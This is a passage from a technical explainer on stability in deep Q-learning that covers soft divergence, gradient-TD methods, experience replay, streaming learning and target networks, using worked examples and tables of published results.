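No run's estimates grew without bound, since none produced the invalid numbers that appear when values overflow. But soft divergence was common. Estimates often grew past a million and then fell back below 100, much as they do in the two-state example with the extra weight.

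The kind of target made a large difference. Computing a target involves selecting an action in the next state and estimating that action's value, and either the current network or the older target network can be used for each step.

| Target | Network that selects the action | Network that supplies the value | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | current | current | 61% |
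| Inverse double Q-learning | older | current | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | older | older | below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | current | older | about 10% |

Using two networks reduces overestimation, the upward error that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. Inverse double Q-learning gets this benefit but doesn't bootstrap on the older network's more stable values, so its 33% suggests that overestimation causes a good part of the problem. Most of the remaining improvement came from bootstrapping on the older network.

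Longer returns, which rely less on bootstrapped values, helped even more. Soft divergence occurred in 94% of plain Q-learning runs with one-step targets and 21% of those with 10-step targets.

The seven sampling methods tested the off-policy part of the triad. Prioritised replay draws transitions with large TD errors more often, which moves the training data further from what the policy would produce. Switching from uniform sampling to the strongest prioritisation raised the rate of soft divergence from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning, and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. A correction that shrinks the updates for over-sampled transitions made soft divergence somewhat less common.

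Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. Instead, plain Q-learning diverged softly in 53% of runs with small networks and 67% with larger ones, while double Q-learning did so in about 10% of runs at every size. The larger networks still scored higher than the small ones.

Agents with unrealistic value estimates usually played worse, but some plain Q-learning agents had values around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, probably because the errors left the order of the actions roughly intact. The plain Q-learning target had the worst overall record, yet the best-scoring setting used it, together with a large network, uniform sampling and 10-step returns, which removed much of the bootstrapping.

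Divergence may not cause the low scores. One-step targets also spread rewards more slowly, which would lower scores in runs of only 20 million frames even if the values stayed realistic. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the triad is harmless in practice, or that it usually makes a deep network's values grow without limit.

### Following the true gradient

Making divergence rarer is not the same as ruling it out. Baird's own remedy was to stop treating the target as a constant. Write δ for the TD error. The residual-gradient method follows the gradient of δ² through both the estimate and the target:

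θ ← θ + α δ [ ∇Q(s, a; θ) − γ∇Q(s′, a′; θ) ]

Here a′ is the best action in s′. When training updates only s1 in the two-state example, this method changes w by −α(2γ − 1)²w, which always shrinks w. With the earlier settings, 100 updates reduce w to about 0.00004 times its starting value. According to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), methods of this kind converge to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with nonlinear approximators and off-policy data.

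The guarantee applies to the error that the method minimises, which may not be the right one. Sutton and Barto give an example without discounting, in which A leads to B or C with equal probability, B then gives a reward of 1, and C gives 0. The true values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Even at these values, the TD error at A is 1/2 if the agent moves to B and −1/2 if it moves to C, so the squared error is above zero because of chance alone. To reduce it, the method moves the values of B and C towards that of A and settles on 3/4 and 1/4. Weight sharing does not cause this problem, since it also occurs with a table.

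The correct objective squares the average TD error rather than averaging the squared errors. Estimating its gradient without bias requires two independent next states from the same state and action, which is known as double sampling. A simulator can supply both, but an agent acting in the world sees only one. Even when this requirement is met, the objective's minimum can differ from the TD learning solution.

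Residual gradients can also be very slow. When training updates only s2 in the two-state example, the semi-gradient rule shrinks w by 0.4% per update, while the residual-gradient rule shrinks it by only 0.004%, because its update is proportional to (1 − γ)² rather than 1 − γ.

### Gradient-TD methods

Gradient-TD methods avoid double sampling by learning the average TD error separately. They rest on the identity

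x² = max_h (2xh − h²)

The maximum occurs at h = x. If x is the average TD error in a state, then a second approximator h(s) can learn it from ordinary samples, in the same way that a network learns any other average. The update then needs only one next state. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, describe three versions. The simplest, GTD2, puts h(s) in place of δ in the residual-gradient update. TDC keeps the usual semi-gradient step and adds a correction, here for state values v(s) with weights w:

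w ← w + α [ δ ∇v(s) − γ h(s) ∇v(s′) ]

In the two-state example, once h has learned the TD error, the correction turns the growth into a decline of α(2γ − 1)²w.

The method minimises only the part of the error that the second approximator, h, can represent, which is called the projected Bellman error. If h is linear, minimising this error is the objective of the original linear gradient-TD methods, and TDC converges to the same solution as TD learning. If h can represent any pattern of error, the objective is again the squared average TD error.

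These methods need an extra set of weights, and the ones that perform better have weaker guarantees. GTD2 should converge to a local optimum, but TDC usually learns better. TDC assumes that h is already accurate, and no proof of its convergence covers nonlinear approximators. The third version, TDRC, adds a penalty of strength β that pulls h towards 0, and it usually does better still. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses TDRC for control in an algorithm called QRC. With β = 0, QRC applies the full correction, and as β grows, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. When QRC converges, it reaches the same solution for every β.

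For years these methods had little place in deep reinforcement learning. One handicap was their one-step targets, which spread rewards slowly. Elelimy and colleagues extended the methods to λ-returns, which are weighted averages of n-step returns of every length. Their algorithm, QRC(λ), learns from each transition as it arrives, without a replay memory. Over 30 seeds, it outperformed Watkins's older Q(λ) and StreamQ, a recent method for the same setting, on all five MinAtar games.

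Elelimy and colleagues also built the correction into PPO. The modified algorithm ran as fast as standard PPO, beat it on two simulated robots, and roughly matched it on two others. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since they tuned its settings but ran PPO with common defaults. The MinAtar result is more relevant to Q-learning, although a higher score alone does not show that the correction prevented divergence.

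*Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (Meyn, 2023) reviews an alternative, Zap Q-learning, which needs more computation but is stable even with nonlinear approximators if the training policy does not depend on the estimates. At every step, it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per weight. For DQN's 1.7 million weights, that matrix would have almost 3 trillion entries.

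### Bounded estimates without convergence

Whether ordinary Q-learning with a linear approximator could be stable without such changes had been an open question for over three decades. Meyn proved that its weights stay bounded if the agent chooses its training actions in a suitable way. One version of the rule, for m actions and a weight vector of length ‖w‖, gives action a the probability

ε/m + (1 − ε) exp(κQ(s, a)/‖w‖) / Σ_b exp(κQ(s, b)/‖w‖)

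When ‖w‖ is below 1, the rule divides by 1 instead. The first term is a small amount of uniform exploration, and the second favours actions with higher values, more strongly for larger κ.

When a large weight vector doubles, every value doubles too, but dividing by ‖w‖ keeps the probabilities unchanged. With a small ε and a large κ, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest current estimate, however large the values become. Its data therefore stay close to on-policy data, and training on such data shrinks large weights. In Baird's counterexample, by contrast, the training policy stays the same while the estimates grow.

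In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) gave a rate at which the average squared length of the weights falls to a bounded level. They did not modify the update or use a target network or replay. In ten runs on Baird's counterexample, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weights stayed bounded throughout 1,500 steps.

The proof does not cover ε-greedy exploration, where a tiny change in the weights can switch the preferred action and abruptly change the data. This does not mean that such exploration causes divergence. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conjectures that other near-greedy rules, such as adding Gaussian noise before picking the best action, would also work if they keep the uniform exploration and the scaling by ‖w‖. For networks, the closest counterpart is a stability proof that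 relies on LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations.

Bounded weights may still be far from the right ones and may never converge. For linear approximators, *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives a finite-time error bound under a further condition. Each greedy policy has its own linear update, and the condition requires that no sequence of these updates can make an error keep growing. The two-state example has only one policy, so the condition requires the average update to shrink w, which it does not do when both states are updated equally often and γ is above 5/6.

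Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, show that without such conditions, even with a single weight and a fixed training policy, there may be no value of that weight at which the average update is zero, or there may be two, with the estimates diverging from some starting points. Meyn's rule guarantees convergence in the one-weight case, though different runs may reach different solutions.

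Learning with two weights can end in a poor policy even when one of the two features is Q∗ itself. Mehta and Meyn showed this in a problem with two states and two actions. Under Meyn's rule, learning has two stable solutions in this problem. One is close to Q∗, and the other leads to a policy that roughly doubles the expected cost. When 500 runs began at a point chosen between the two solutions, about half ended at each. Gradient descent on the squared average TD error, which residual-gradient methods aim to do, also had two stable solutions.

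Choosing actions entirely at random removed the bad solution in this problem, but a fixed training policy destabilises the one-weight example, so no exploration rule is safe in every case. Convergence also doesn't show which solution a run has found. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that these algorithms can settle on poor policies without any diagnostic sign. Mehta and Meyn recommend training several times, estimating how well each policy performs, and keeping the best.

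## Correlated samples and experience replay

In the two-state example, whether the estimates diverged depended on how often training updated each state. With shared weights, the order of the updates also matters. Agents collect data in long runs of near-duplicates. Consecutive frames of a game differ by a few pixels, and an agent that enters a room usually stays there for a while. A table can take such data in almost any order, because updating one entry doesn't change the others. In a network, fitting the current data by gradient descent partly undoes the fit to earlier data.

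### A long spell in one part of a maze

Suppose a maze has a west wing next to the exit, with a true value of 1, and a dead-end east wing, with a true value of 0. As in the chain, each value is a weighted sum of features, the two unit-length feature vectors have an inner product of 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.5. Both estimates start at 0. Every update uses the true value as its target, to exclude the effects of bootstrapping. The agent makes 20 updates in each wing, either finishing all the west updates before starting the east ones or alternating between the wings.

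| Method and order | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Table, either order | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Shared weights, two long spells | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Shared weights, alternating | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| True value | 1 | 0 |

The first spell raises the estimate for the west wing to 1 and the estimate for the east wing to 0.8. The second spell brings the east wing's estimate back to 0, which lowers the west wing's by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, to 0.36. Another pair of spells would raise the west wing's estimate only to 0.59, whereas 40 more alternating updates would raise it to 0.997. Both cases use the same samples, and the same weights would fit them.

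A real agent also chooses where to go next. After the spell in the east, its estimate for the west wing is too low, so it may go there less often and collect less of the data that would correct the estimate. Mnih and colleagues described this loop using the example of an agent whose best action is to move left. Most of its new samples then come from the left-hand side, but if an update makes moving right look better, most will come from the right. They warned that the weights could get stuck in a poor local minimum or even diverge. A single update often changes DQN's preferred actions, so these switches can happen without any new evidence.

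Averaging over a batch does little to help if the batch consists of consecutive steps. If n samples each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For 32 samples with ρ = 0.9, this variance is 0.90σ², so the batch is hardly more informative than one sample. If the samples were independent, it would be 0.03σ².

### How replay works

Lin introduced experience replay in 1992, about two decades before DQN. DQN stores a transition after every action. After every fourth action, it takes one gradient step on 32 stored transitions, each drawn with equal probability. Once the memory holds a million transitions, each new one overwrites the oldest. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) describes the usual implementation, a circular buffer.

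At these settings, a transition appears in eight batches on average before the agent discards it. The agent samples each batch from the last million steps, or about 18 hours of play, so only about one batch in ten contains two transitions that occurred within 100 steps of each other.

Replay also weakens the feedback loop, because the training data come from many past policies and change slowly when the current policy changes. But replay can only draw on transitions still in the memory. An agent that spent more than a million steps in the east wing would have no transitions from the west left to train on.

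Experience replay also requires an off-policy learning algorithm, because most stored transitions come from older weights. Mnih and colleagues gave this as a reason for choosing Q-learning. DQN thus avoids the harm from correlated data by relying more heavily on off-policy learning, which is one part of the deadly triad.

### Switching replay off

Mnih and colleagues measured replay's contribution by training DQN with and without it, and with and without the target network. They tried three learning rates for each combination and trained each agent for 10 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount. Disabling either component harmed performance, and they concluded that DQN's success depended critically on replay. They compared each agent's highest average score from evaluations every 250,000 frames, so the results don't show whether an agent later got worse. The comparison also can't separate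 replay's two main benefits, because an agent without replay neither mixes nor reuses its data.

In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024), Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues trained DQN on 58 Atari games with replay memories holding between one and a million transitions. The median score was poor with small and moderate memories and improved with large ones, though not always steadily.

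### How large a memory, and how old

A million frames of 84 by 84 pixels take up about 7 gigabytes even if the agent stores each frame only once. Replay also adds two settings that a table does not need, namely the capacity of the memory and the number of updates per step. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, showed how these two determine the age of the data:

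updates per step = age of the oldest transition / capacity

A transition's age can be measured as the number of updates made since the agent collected it. DQN makes one update every four steps, so when its memory of a million transitions is full, the oldest is 250,000 updates old. Enlarging the memory while keeping the number of updates per step fixed therefore makes the data more varied but also staler.

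To separate these effects, Fedus and colleagues varied capacity and age independently in Rainbow, which adds several later improvements to DQN. They used 14 Atari games with three seeds each. The table gives the median change in score relative to the standard settings.

| Capacity (transitions) | Oldest transition 25,000 updates old | 250,000 updates | 2.5 million updates | 25 million updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
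| 100,000 | −31.9% | −70.0% | −78.1% | −74.9% |
| 316,000 | +12.4% | −57.4% | −73.9% | −76.6% |
| 1 million | +16.9% | 0 | −56.8% | −77.4% |
| 3.16 million | not run | +13.0% | −16.7% | −72.1% |
| 10 million | not run | +18.3% | +28.7% | −54.6% |

Both larger memories and fresher data generally helped. However, every run had the same number of updates, so agents that made fewer updates per step played more. With a million transitions no older than 25,000 updates, Rainbow played ten times as many frames as usual, which could account for much of its gain. The effect of capacity is easier to isolate because three of the settings share the standard ratio of one update per four steps. Among these, the result rises from −31.9% to 0 and then to +28.7% as the memory grows from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, even though the data get older.

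Fresher data did not help in every game. With the largest memory, cutting the data's maximum age from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates lowered the scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare. Agents that trained only on recent data seemed unable to find the rewards.

Making the original DQN's memory ten times larger barely changed its score (+0.1% with the usual updates per step, −0.4% with the age held fixed). Fedus and colleagues traced the difference between DQN and Rainbow to n-step returns, which only Rainbow uses. Of the four components that separate the two agents, only n-step returns let DQN benefit from more memory when added, and only their removal stopped Rainbow from benefiting.

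This was unexpected, because uncorrected n-step returns have no theoretical justification off-policy. The n observed rewards come from an old policy's actions, and a larger memory contains data from older policies. Fedus and colleagues first tested whether discounting explained the result, since n-step targets multiply the bootstrapped value by γⁿ instead of γ, which should make the deadly triad less dangerous. The larger memory still did not help when they used γⁿ in a one-step target. Noise was a better-supported explanation. A sum of n rewards varies more than a single reward, and a larger, more varied memory may steady the learning. When they made the games less random, the benefit of a larger memory shrank, most of all for large n, but did not disappear, so noise is at most part of the explanation.

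Age is also only a rough measure of how off-policy the data are. Recent work on training language models by reinforcement learning faces the same problem, though it adjusts the policy directly rather than through Q-values. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) discards stored outputs at a fixed age, because with a fixed capacity the maximum age would vary between settings. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) instead checks whether stored data still fit the current policy. Older data failed this check more often, but some of the youngest data failed it too.

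### Prioritised replay

Uniform sampling gives every stored transition the same chance, however much or little there is to learn from it. If only one transition in a full memory contains a reward, DQN draws it about once every 31,000 updates. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduced a scheme that draws transitions with large TD errors more often. In the notation of *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), transition i has the probability

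P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α

where p_i is the size of its TD error plus a small constant, so that no transition has zero probability. The exponent α, which is not the learning rate here, sets how strongly the errors count. At α = 0 sampling is uniform, and at α = 1 a transition with ten times the priority comes up ten times as often. If the rewarded transition has a priority of 1 and all the others have 0.01, α = 1 brings it up about once every 310 updates.

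This changes the training distribution, and in a network the distribution affects the solution. To compensate, each sampled update gets a weight

w_i = (1 / (N P(i)))^β

divided by the largest such weight, where N is the number of stored transitions. At β = 1 the weights cancel the oversampling on average, so the agent takes many small steps on a surprising transition instead of a few large ones. β starts low and rises to 1 during training.

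DQN with prioritised replay outperformed DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. However, the agent updates a transition's priority only when it draws that transition, so it may go a long time without replaying one whose error has since grown. Chance also produces large TD errors, as in the example where A leads to B or C at random, and these persist no matter how accurate the estimates are. In van Hasselt's experiments, strong prioritisation also made soft divergence more common. Prioritisation doesn't explain how Rainbow copes with a large memory either, because Fedus and colleagues found that Rainbow still benefited from a large memory without prioritisation.

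### Learning from another network's data

A network can fail to learn from good, well-mixed data if another network chose the actions, so correlation is not the only problem with an agent's data. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this with pairs of networks of identical design. The active network chose every action, while the passive one learned from the same data without acting. The passive network generally failed to learn adequately, although the data were good enough for the active one. Fujimoto and colleagues had observed the same effect in 2019.

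Tabular theory does not predict this, because two tables that receive the same transitions converge to the same values for every state and action that keeps appearing in the data, whichever agent acted. In the passive-learning experiments, the two networks usually agreed on the values of the actions that the active one preferred, but agreed less on the values of other actions. After 100 million steps, their preferred actions differed in more than 75% of states on average across 57 games. Some of these disagreements must have been between actions of nearly equal value, but the passive networks' poor scores mean that many were not.

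This is probably because the two networks make different errors. Suppose the passive network overestimates the value of entering the east wing. An active agent with this error would go there, find nothing and lower the estimate. But the active twin may already have a more accurate estimate and stay away, so the shared data would contain few examples that could correct the passive network. The passive network's errors can even grow, because updates for other states keep changing its value estimate for the rarely tried action.

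An agent therefore needs data that test its own current errors, and old data do this less well as the policy changes. This is another reason fresh data may have helped Rainbow, and it may also explain part of the benefit of policy churn.

### Learning without a buffer

Some agents protect against correlated data without replay by collecting experience from many copies of the environment in parallel, but this requires a simulator or many machines. Elsayed and colleagues studied the hardest case, streaming learning, in which one agent uses each transition once as it arrives and then discards it.

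Elsayed and colleagues reduced DQN's replay memory and batch to a single transition, and also ran plain Q-learning with a deep network. Both methods stayed close to random play in aggregate after 200 million frames, even with the best of 30 configurations for each game.

Their own method, Stream-Q, starts with a replacement for the lost memory. An eligibility trace z keeps a fading sum of recent gradients, so that each TD error also corrects the states that came shortly before:

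z ← γλz + ∇Q(s, a; θ)

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8, a gradient's contribution to the trace shrinks by about a fifth at every step. The trace stores one number per weight, however long the agent runs. Stream-Q resets the trace whenever the agent takes an action other than the one with the highest value, because later rewards then no longer reflect the policy the agent is learning about.

The remaining components limit the damage that a single unusual sample can do:

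- Running averages bring the inputs and rewards to a standard scale, which would otherwise differ greatly between games.
- LayerNorm keeps the activations in each layer in a similar range as the data drift. About 95% of the weights start at zero, which reduces early interference between dissimilar states.
- A new optimiser bounds every update. For each weight it computes the proposed change u = δz, with δ the TD error, and keeps a slowly decaying record v of the largest recent size of u. The weight then moves by αu/v.

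Since v is never smaller than the current u, no weight can move by more than the learning rate α in one step. RMSProp, the optimiser in the original DQN, has a looser limit that depends on its decay rate. With a decay rate of 0.999, a large gradient after a run of very small ones can move a weight by almost 32 times the learning rate. The 2024 version of Stream-Q scaled down the whole update at once, which made the updates too small in large networks. A 2026 revision introduced the new optimiser.

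The revision gives exact Atari scores for Stream-SARSA, a method similar to Stream-Q that bootstraps on the action the agent takes next. Scores on each game range from 0, for random play or worse, to 1, for the best result of any method compared.

| Method | Stored transitions | Median score over 58 games |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with a one-transition memory | 1 | below 0.001 |
| Plain Q-learning | none | 0.148 |
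| DQN | 1,000,000 | 0.662 |
| Stream-SARSA | none | 0.975 |

Stream-SARSA used the same settings for every game, and those settings came from MinAtar rather than Atari. The result shows that a network can learn from highly correlated data if something else keeps its updates under control. It does not mean that a replay memory is harmful, because DQN also clips its rewards and lacks the new optimiser and the traces. A DQN with the same additions might do just as well or better.

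No single component accounts for this. When Elsayed and colleagues removed the components from Stream-Q one at a time, scores on Frostbite fell sharply without LayerNorm, input scaling, reward scaling or traces. On Enduro, only removing the optimiser made much difference.

Streaming may have an advantage when the environment changes, because the agent has no outdated data to train on. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot on a floor that switched between rough and slippery every 2 million steps. The performance of SAC, with a memory of a million transitions, collapsed after the first switch and never properly recovered. Stream-AC, which applies the same components to a method with a separate policy network, recovered after every switch and improved over repeated visits to each surface. Stale data can explain SAC's initial collapse but not its long-term failure,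 since new transitions had replaced all the old ones well before the next switch. Giving SAC a smaller memory helped only in some periods.

Streaming also makes learning possible on very small devices. On a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, Stream-Q learned a version of Pong from the screen with a network of 4,539 weights. Over a 500,000-step run, its share of games won rose from about 45% in the first 50,000 steps to about 97% in the last 50,000. Storing a million of the game's small frames would have taken about a gigabyte.

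Stream-Q's bounded steps can slow divergence, but they don't remove its cause, the semi-gradient update. QRC(λ) corrects the gradient, and it beat an earlier version of Stream-Q on MinAtar.

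## Moving targets and target networks

In ordinary regression the targets are fixed, so recorded sale prices don't change when a network revises its estimates of house prices. In Q-learning with a network, moving an estimate towards its target also moves the target. The target moves 72% as far as the estimate for A in the chain with shared weights, and 1.98 times as far for s1 in the two-state example. The maximum can also change the target's direction suddenly. If an update changes which action in s′ has the highest value, later targets follow the new action's value instead.

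Stream-Q keeps the targets from moving much by limiting the size of each weight update. DQN computes its targets from an older copy of the weights, and Mnih and colleagues found in 2015 that its scores fell when it used the current weights instead.

### Two ways to slow the target

Two rules for updating the target network's weights θ⁻ are common. DQN makes a full copy every T updates (the C of the earlier listing):

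θ⁻ ← θ

The alternative is a running average, also known as Polyak averaging, which moves θ⁻ slightly after every update:

θ⁻ ← (1 − τ)θ⁻ + τθ

With τ = 0.01, the weights in the average are about 100 updates old. The average changes gradually, whereas the periodic copy stays fixed and then changes all at once. Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* that running averages have worked well in control problems, while practitioners usually prefer periodic copies for complex networks.

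*Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* (Lee and He, 2019) gave early convergence guarantees for both rules. The guarantees apply only when a linear approximator evaluates the policy that collects the data, a case where ordinary TD learning already converges. In the paper's simulations, the versions with a target network learned more slowly at first but ended with smaller and less variable errors.

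### A series of regression problems

While θ⁻ stands still, the targets no longer depend on θ. The semi-gradient is then the true gradient of an ordinary regression loss. If training ran to completion before each copy, the weights after period n + 1 would be

θ_n+1 = argmin_θ average of [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ_n) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

This procedure is fitted Q-iteration. In each period, the network solves one regression problem, and the solution supplies the targets for the next. Boyan and Moore alternated between computing targets and fitting them in the same way in 1995, and their method still diverged when they used a quadratic approximation on an easy task.

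DQN copies its weights to the target network every T updates, whether or not the regression on the current targets has converged. Setting T to 1 gives plain Q-learning, and a very large T approaches fitted Q-iteration. Holding the targets fixed between copies makes each regression easier, but the solutions to successive regressions may still move away from Q∗.

### The two-state example with a frozen target

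In the two-state example, the estimates are w and 2w, and both states lead to s2. With a frozen weight w⁻, both states have the target 2γw⁻. If they count equally, the regression minimises

(2γw⁻ − w)² + (2γw⁻ − 2w)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w = 6γw⁻, so each completed period multiplies w by 6γ/5. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 1.188, so w grows without limit. Divergence begins when γ exceeds 5/6, the same threshold as without a target network.

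The table shows w after 1,000 rounds, starting from w = 1. Each round updates w using both states together, with a learning rate of 0.1, which closes half the gap between w and the solution of the current regression.

| Rounds between copies | w at γ = 0.8 | w at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no freezing) | 0.000000002 | 10³⁹ |
| 10 | 0.017 | 30 million |
| 100 | 0.66 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 1.19 |

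Freezing the target slows divergence at γ = 0.99 and slows convergence at γ = 0.8 just as much. A training run could easily end before the divergence became noticeable.

The growth comes from fitting the targets, as the first period shows. The estimates start at 1 and 2, and both targets are 1.98, so the Bellman operator has reduced the largest value slightly, as it should. But no single weight can produce 1.98 for both states. The best fit gives 1.188 and 2.376, which raises the largest value above 2. Making w⁻ a slow running average of w does not prevent this, because w settles near 1.188w⁻ and w⁻ keeps moving towards that larger value.

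In Baird's counterexample, the weights can produce any set of values, so completing the fit before each copy to the target network reproduces the targets exactly and shrinks the largest error by the factor γ. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, ran the counterexample with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.01. The estimates diverged when the weights were copied every 1, 5 or 10 updates, and converged when the copies were 500 or more updates apart.

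A frozen target can also make a stable problem unstable. Suppose the estimate for s2 is −2w instead of 2w, and training updates only s1. Ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies w by 0.702 at each update and converges. Fitting w completely to each frozen target instead multiplies it by −1.98, so the estimates alternate in sign and grow. Learning converges if w is copied to the target network every 10 updates, but not if it is copied every 11. Piché and colleagues proved that target networks can destabilise TD learning in this way. They also showed that, when the features have few dimensions, a target network cannot stabilise learning that is already unstable.

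### What a guarantee needs

A proof of convergence therefore needs something besides the target network. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, added a ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards 0 at every update:

w ← w + α(δx − ηw)

Here x is the feature vector, δ is the TD error computed with the target network, and η is the strength of the penalty. The target network tracks w through a running average that becomes ever slower relative to w, and two projections keep the weights within a large ball. Linear Q-learning then converges if the features are small enough. The training policy can change with the estimates and differ greatly from the greedy policy, as long as it varies smoothly and keeps exploring.

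In the two-state example, a penalty above 0.47 makes each completed period shrink w. This pulls w towards the right answer because the true values there are 0, but in general the penalty changes the solution. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022) showed in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* that, for a table whose N entries are updated equally often, the method solves a problem with a discount factor of γ/(1 + ηN) instead of γ. With 100 entries and η = 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.495, so the agent may learn a short-sighted policy. On Baird's counterexample, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the target network converged even without the penalty, while the standard methods diverged even with a mild one.

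Chen and colleagues kept the original problem and clipped the target network's values instead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so they limited every bootstrapped value to that size. With this change, the expected error of linear Q-learning is at most the sum of four terms: the initial error, which is multiplied by γ each period; the error from unfinished regressions; the noise in the samples; and the approximator's worst error in fitting a set of targets, divided by 1 − γ.

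The last term can be very large. With clipping at 100, w in the two-state example levels off at 59.4, but the correct value is 0. The worst fitting error is 39.6, so the bound allows an error of 3,960 in a problem where no value can exceed 100.

The policy may still be optimal despite such errors. Chen and colleagues tested a related problem with two states, two actions and one weight, in which each completed period also multiplies a positive weight by 6γ/5, then adds 1. With a target network alone, the weight diverged. With truncation added, it settled at a value that gave the optimal policy, even though no weight could represent Q∗. They proved that their method's expected error stays within the bound, but not that the method always settles.

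Neither of these proofs extends to neural networks, for which even the regression within one period may have no guarantee of reaching the best fit. Fellows and colleagues do cover nonlinear approximators and off-policy data, but only for evaluating a fixed policy, without the maximum in the Q-learning target. They assume that a completed fit brings the weights closer to a solution, by a factor F below 1, and that the regression loss curves upwards in every direction. For a small enough fixed learning rate, the error then shrinks to a level set by the noise if

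T > 1 + log[(1 − F)/(D + F)] / log(1 − αλ)

where D bounds how much one ordinary TD step can enlarge the error and λ is the smallest curvature of the loss. For F = 0.85 and D = 1.5, a period of 28 updates is enough when αλ = 0.1, but αλ = 0.001 requires about 2,750. A loss that is nearly flat in some direction therefore needs a long period.

The two-state example fails the first assumption because its factor is 1.188. Fellows and colleagues prove that adding a suitable penalty can always make the assumption hold without changing the solutions, but the penalty needs tuning for each problem. They also found that target networks lose their advantage if the learning rate falls to zero while T stays fixed. The weights then change so little in each period that the old and new targets are almost the same, and the method behaves like ordinary TD learning.

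### Stability against delay

Old targets delay learning. In a chain of fifty states, a table with a frozen target can carry the effect of the final reward back only one state each time the target is updated with a new copy of the table. If copies are 10,000 updates apart, the first state's target stays at 0 for 490,000 updates. Generalisation between states can shorten this delay, as can n-step returns, but a long gap between copies still slows the spread of new information.

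Piché and colleagues measured this trade-off in a small maze of four rooms, where they could calculate the true values, which all lay between 0 and 1. When the agent took half its actions at random and copied the network every 10 updates, the typical largest error was slightly above 1, a sign of soft divergence, and the agent performed badly. Performance improved as the interval between copies increased to 100 updates. Beyond 250, the errors clustered just below 1 and performance was poor again, this time because the agent had barely learned.

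Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, asked whether T should stay fixed at all. For a table, they proved that the expected largest error E_n at the start of period n satisfies

E_n+1 ≤ γE_n + η_n

where η_n is now the error left by the unfinished regression. It falls roughly as 1/√T_n for a period of T_n updates. Early in training E_n is large, so even a rough regression makes progress and a short period saves time. Near the solution the regression error dominates, and only longer periods can reduce it.

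Their main result is that every fixed period is suboptimal under this error bound. With the best fixed period, the number of samples needed to reach an accuracy of ε grows as log(1/ε)/ε². If the length of the nth period is instead proportional to γ^(−2n/3), the number of samples grows as 1/ε². At γ = 0.99, each period is then about 0.7% longer than the last, so the length doubles roughly every hundred periods.

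A logarithmic saving is modest, but the experiments suggest a larger practical benefit. In a small grid world, over 50 seeds, the agent soon stopped improving with a fixed period of 1,000 and learned slowly with one of 100,000. With a growing period, it learned quickly and kept improving. Weissmann and colleagues also found that growing periods made DQN training considerably more stable on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. They replaced DQN's usual optimiser with plain gradient descent to match the theory, so the schedule still needs testing with the optimisers that most agents use.

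### Copying only the last layer

A target network also doubles the memory the networks need. Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning*, keep an old copy of only the last layer, which is linear and small compared with the rest of the network. The current network computes the features, and this frozen layer, or head, turns them into values for the target. The target can still move when the features change, but less than it would without the copy.

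To reduce the delay, they give the network K further heads and train each on targets from the one before:

loss = Σ_k=1..K [ r + γ max_a′ Q_k−1(s′, a′) − Q_k(s, a) ]²

Head 0 is frozen, and the targets are treated as constants. Head 1 learns one application of the Bellman operator, head 2 learns the next, and so on, all from the same data. Every T steps, each head copies the next head's weights, so head 0 is then frozen with the weights head 1 had learned. The agent picks one of the trained heads at random for each action.

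Vincent and colleagues ran their main test on 15 Atari games, with five seeds each, and kept DQN's other settings standard. They compared the area under the learning curve, which amounts to the average score over all of training and so rewards fast learning. The table shows the difference from the same agent with a full target network.

| Setting | No target network | Copied last layer, several Bellman steps |
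|---|---|---|
| DQN with LayerNorm, 15 games | −10% | +6% (K = 9) |
| DQN without LayerNorm, 15 games | −60% | −15% (K = 3) |
| Larger network with LayerNorm, 10 games | −8% | gap closed at large K |
| Learning from a fixed dataset, 10 games | −26% | −6% (K = 9) |

The performance drop from removing the target network depends heavily on the rest of the design. LayerNorm alone reduced the drop from 60% to 10%, and some methods use normalisation to do without a target network.

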